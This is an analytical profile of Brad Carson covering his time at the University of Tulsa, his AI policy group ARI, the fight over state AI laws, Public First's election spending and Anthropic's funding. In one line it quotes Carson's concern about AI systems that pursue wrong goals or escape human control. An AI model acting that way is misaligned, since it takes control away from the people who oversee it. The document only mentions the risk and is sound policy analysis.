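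Carson was not responsible for all of this. Much of the debt predated his presidency, and the small freshman class arrived more than a year after he left. Visa restrictions had also reduced the number of international graduate students, which was growing when he resigned. In March 2026 the provost, Jennifer Airey, told students that "we made a lot of mistakes with the budget" and promised not to repeat them the next year, according to The Collegian's *Administration discusses student concerns at State of the University*. She seems to have meant the first budget year after Carson's departure. She also said that academic programmes were under review and that those with few students were most at risk.

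### The Honors College after Carson

Airey had become provost shortly before Rick Dickson, a former athletic director, took over as interim president on 18 June 2025. One of Airey's first acts was to abolish Frey's post. Frey went to what she thought was a budget meeting, ready to offer a 20% cut, and found the head of human resources there. By her account, the university told her that honors needed a new direction and that it could not afford her, and said her performance was not the reason. Her last day as dean was 30 June, but she remained a professor of philosophy.

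The university also cut the assistant dean's post and the staff who ran events, admissions and community service. Christopher Frey, who chaired the philosophy department and is married to Jennifer Frey, wrote that honors classes had grown by at least a third and that at least five of the most experienced teachers would not return.

The decision drew national criticism, much of it from conservatives and advocates of great books courses. Robert P. George, a Princeton professor and adviser to the college, called it "spectacular, breathtaking foolishness". Brennan VanderVeen, a graduate, had stopped donating after True Commitment and resumed because of the college, but now wondered whether resuming was a mistake.

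Some critics suspected a political motive. Bates and Steve McGuire, of the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, noted that Airey had co-directed a campus institute on trauma and injustice. That is weak evidence, and the later cuts across the university make the financial explanation more plausible. Jennifer Frey's best reply to the financial argument is that the grants and gifts she had raised left with her, so the university would have saved less than it appeared to.

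The university insisted that the students' experience would not change. It soon restored the title of dean and gave it to Blaine Greteman, already dean of arts and sciences, effective 15 August. In *A&S Dean Blaine Greteman to lead Honors College*, the university promised that the great books and small seminars would continue. Christopher Frey thought the one-third increase in class size had already ruined the seminar format, though the classes may still have been fairly small. Jennifer Frey had worked on honors full time, while Greteman also had another college to run.

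In a July 2025 essay for The New York Times, quoted in The Point's *Can the Humanities Be Saved*, Jennifer Frey argued that traditional liberal education can win over students and donors and still lose "with those in power". Her experience at Tulsa only partly fits that argument. The college existed because Carson, as president, wanted it and was willing to revive a philosophy department to get it. Frey, the founding dean, lost that position a month after he left.

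## Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public First and his views on AI

Carson and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, launched Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in March 2024, while Carson was still running the University of Tulsa. Gastfriend is ARI's executive director, and Carson is president of ARI and leads its affiliate, the Center for Responsible Innovation. They set ARI up to be nonpartisan and independent of the technology industry, and argued from the start that government should regulate AI as it regulates everything else. According to Roll Call, though, ARI reports receiving money from philanthropies associated with founders of eBay and Facebook.

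Much of Carson's own work is persuading people in Congress. He told Roll Call that members are "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues", so he pays close attention to their staff, who he thinks understand both the good and the bad uses of AI.

Most of ARI's requests have been fairly moderate. It supported more money for the Commerce Department. It also supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in April 2025 and which makes social media platforms remove intimate images, including deepfakes, posted without consent. In September 2025 ARI organised a letter in which 40 economists asked the government to collect better data on how AI affects work. In May 2026 it proposed requiring AI companies to pass a safety review before they can win federal contracts.

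### The fight over state AI laws

ARI's best-known campaign is against preemption, federal action that overrides state laws. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute that opposed the freeze, pointed out that Congress had no plan to replace the state protections with federal ones. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's version, a state that kept regulating AI could lose its share of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure and rural internet service.

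People who favour preemption object to what an industry-funded advertisement, quoted by KERA News (2026), called a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Their objection is reasonable, since a company that sells the same product everywhere would rather follow one law than 50. But the way to fix this is to pass a national standard, which the freeze did not include.

ARI collected national figures' statements against the freeze on a website, held a press conference with state lawmakers and led a petition drive. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill. ARI deserves some credit, but the margin was so large that probably no single group was decisive.

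BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reports that the idea returned within months, when House leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill in November 2025. That attempt also failed. President Trump then signed an executive order, which Carson also opposed, telling federal agencies to sue states with certain AI regulations or withhold funding from them. An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to do that.

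In March 2026 the White House released broad ideas for a federal AI law. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who was to help negotiate it, admitted that "we have a big challenge ahead of us", according to *Tech* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Meanwhile, several states passed laws requiring AI developers to be more open, though AI bills stalled in some Republican-led states. So far ARI's side has kept Congress from blocking state laws but has not obtained the strong federal standard it would prefer.

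### His views on AI

Carson gave his fullest account of his thinking about AI in a May 2025 talk, *14 Ways of Looking at AI* (Carson, 2025). He presented 14 questions he had not settled and tentatively answered a few.

Carson's answer to whether AI would revolutionise war was "not yet and maybe never". He thought AI would help the military analyse huge amounts of intelligence, but that commanders should not rely on it in the chaos of battle, where events rarely resemble the data a system learned from. He compared the drones in Ukraine to roadside bombs or a new kind of artillery, and called the enthusiasm for military AI "a bit of a fad". He said American forces always love the next piece of technology, a view he took partly from Carl Builder's book *The Masks of War*.

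He left open one large exception, which was that AI might be able to find submarines in the deep ocean. That could turn the most secure part of the American nuclear arsenal into the most vulnerable, and he complained that hardly anyone had studied the possibility. He also did not discuss cyber operations, where his point about chaotic battlefields applies less. Anthropic (2026) has since reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

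When discussing bioweapons, Carson drew on a terrorism course he had taught at the University of Virginia, in which he asked students why terrorists prefer explosives and guns. His answer was that simple methods work. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $500,000 to carry out, by the estimate he used, and did trillions of dollars of damage. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a billion dollars and highly trained scientists, struggled to make the nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway, far fewer than it had hoped.

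This usefully corrects the assumption that anyone who could build such a weapon would. But part of Carson's explanation is that these weapons are hard to make, and the worry is that AI will make them easier to build. The history of terrorism from when they were hard to make is therefore weak evidence of what a group like Aum Shinrikyo would do with an expert AI assistant.

#### Energy

Carson expected energy to be the main limit on AI in the United States, and had a bet with a friend about it. He said AI data centres used about 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and might soon use 500 or more. He also said they needed about five gigawatts of continuous power, which would grow to 80 or 100. Supplying 80 gigawatts would take about 75 more reactors of roughly one gigawatt each, like the one at Three Mile Island, and he did not believe the country could build them in five or six years.

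The figures do not fit together. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt of continuous power comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours a year:

| Carson's figure | Energy per year | Continuous power |
|---|---|---|
| AI at 1% of US electricity | 40 TWh | 4.6 GW |
| AI data centres in 2025 | 100 TWh | 11.4 GW |
| High forecast | 500 TWh | 57 GW |
| 75 reactors of one gigawatt | 657 TWh | 75 GW |

His figure of five gigawatts matches another of his estimates, that AI uses perhaps 1% of American electricity, but 100 terawatt-hours is two and a half times that amount. His high forecast would need 57 reactors running continuously. The 80 gigawatts could be a reasonable figure for the capacity of data centres that are not always busy, but he described it as continuous demand. His conclusion still holds after the correction, because building 57 reactors in six years is also unrealistic.

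The bet is still undecided, but Carson correctly warned that Americans would resist hosting data centres for a technology whose own makers say it will take their jobs. In November 2026, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

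#### Older systems and weaker institutions

Carson thought policymakers paid too much attention to generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. Predictive systems already help decide who gets credit, and they estimate which offenders are likely to commit new crimes and which families might abuse their children. He said the evidence is that these systems "hardly work better than humans", which he considered a more basic problem than their bias. Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, reach them dozens of times a day and, in his view, confine them to opinions they already hold.

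In January 2026, Carson told Roll Call that algorithmic discrimination, dangers to children, and students' reliance on chatbots damage democracy and people's ability to think about the future. He said that "as the institutions become degraded, they'll be harder to use" when the country has to deal with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape human control.

The argument is attractive to someone building a coalition because it gives people who worry about today's harms and people who worry about catastrophe a reason to work together. It is plausible, but Carson gives no evidence of how large the effect is, and the same harms that weaken institutions may also give them a reason to act. He expects voters' fears about jobs and children to push Congress into regulating AI.

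#### China and jobs

In the 2025 talk, Carson was unsure how much export controls on chips achieve. The controls can hold a rival back for a long time if Western companies' lead in chipmaking will last 15 or 20 years, but if the Chinese company Huawei can soon supply the same customers, the United States loses sales and gains little. He said he could not judge which experts were right. But ARI backed the GAIN AI Act that September as a way to regain some control over exports to China. By January 2026, Carson was saying he would support candidates who opposed selling America's best chips there.

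Carson is more sceptical about a race with China, which he called the strongest argument in Washington against regulating AI at home. He said arms races usually end in great expense and no real gain, and that nobody had explained to him what winning this one would mean. This scepticism is consistent with support for denying China chips, since doing so does not require abandoning safety rules. But it is difficult to campaign on the Chinese threat without strengthening the argument for a race.

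Carson has also become more certain that AI will displace workers. In 2025 he called job losses an open question on which economists disagreed, and described how drugs and despair had followed the loss of light manufacturing in his old congressional district. Eight months later he told Roll Call that machines "will soon" displace the work people do for a living. This is partly why he thinks philosophy and the humanities will matter more.

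### Public First and the 2026 elections

Carson founded Public First in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and they hoped to raise $50 million. The network has a non-profit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors, and several super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a third committee, also called Public First, supports both.

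They were responding to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

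Leading the Future also has an arm for each party, which lets it send opposite messages to different voters. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that the group's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", while another AI-funded advertisement promoted a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

#### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against him when Public First's Democratic arm put in its first $450,000 in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Stan reports that by the June vote, Leading the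 Future had spent more than $8.1 million and Public First about $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, as saying that Public First had wanted to boast of electing "a vocal AI regulation champion". It failed to do so despite spending nearly twice as much as its rival, Leading the Future. Leading the Future also gained little, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. The race is a poor test of what AI money can do because Lasher had other support, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

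#### November

Public First's results in the general election split almost entirely by party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) names four Democrats the group supported, Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener, and all of them won. Of the five Republicans Gage names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Leading the Future lost the three competitive races Gage counts, including a Senate race in South Carolina on which it spent $4.8 million. But Jared Moskowitz, whom it supported in Florida, beat one of the Republicans Public First supported.

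Carson told Politico afterwards, "We showed our might," but the record does not really support him. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and a network that simply backed Democrats would have done better than Public First. The Republican losses also hurt Public First's plan to build support in both parties.

Carson has better evidence for his claim that the public agrees with him, although people can agree with a policy without basing their vote on it. In June, Rogelberg cited research in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim nevertheless thinks that AI decided few votes outside local contests, but also that the new Democratic majorities have made strong AI legislation much more likely.

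### The criticism over AI industry money

In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections, a restriction revealed by Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Many earlier reports, including Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), had treated the gift as campaign money. Neither Anthropic nor Carson's group had corrected them, and Transformer argued that the mistake probably helped Public First look like a serious rival to Leading the Future. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and said that neither gift could be used for any federal, state or local election.

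The restriction limits election spending less than it seems to, because a non-profit of this kind may spend money on elections as long as that is not its main activity, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Each dollar of Anthropic's that Public First Action spends on public education therefore lets it spend almost a dollar from other donors on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network, and some of the company's researchers gave to the network's super PACs.

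Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI, arguing that a tiny group of companies and rich individuals is drowning out everyone else in the debate over how to regulate AI, whichever rules they prefer. Others suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would benefit itself. Vice President JD Vance has said that AI companies' requests for regulation feel like a "Trojan horse", and worries that heavy rules would shut out smaller competitors.

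Carson defends the money as a counterweight. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), he said that every dollar showed politicians that none of them would "stand alone when they back AI safeguards". He has also said Public First needs less money than its opponents because the public is on its side. These arguments explain why he wants the money but do not answer the objection to its source. His position is also awkward for a politician who attacked special-interest donations in his first campaign.

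Two facts count in Carson's favour. ARI was fighting preemption and supporting chip export controls in 2025, before Anthropic's first gift, so Anthropic did not buy those positions. Anthropic also did not provide most of the network's money. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the company as the chief funder, but Anthropic had given $20 million of the more than $80 million that Public First Action had raised by the end of June 2026. Even after the July gift, the company's share could not have been more than about 40%. But Public First Action does not have to disclose who gave the rest, so voters cannot judge how much of it also came from people with a stake in AI.

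### A possible run for president

Politico reported on 13 November 2026 that Carson was likely to run. According to Political Wire, Politico mentioned a push from donor groups that share his views and said the midterms had emboldened AI safety advocates. Carson does not appear to have announced anything by early December.

As a candidate, Carson would start a long way behind. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a guide published on 1 December, covers eight leading potential candidates but not Carson. He has not won an election since 2002. He would also have to give up his role in Public First's super PACs, because they could not legally coordinate their spending with his campaign. A candidate with little chance of winning might still get the others to say what they would do about AI, but Carson has not said whether that is his aim.
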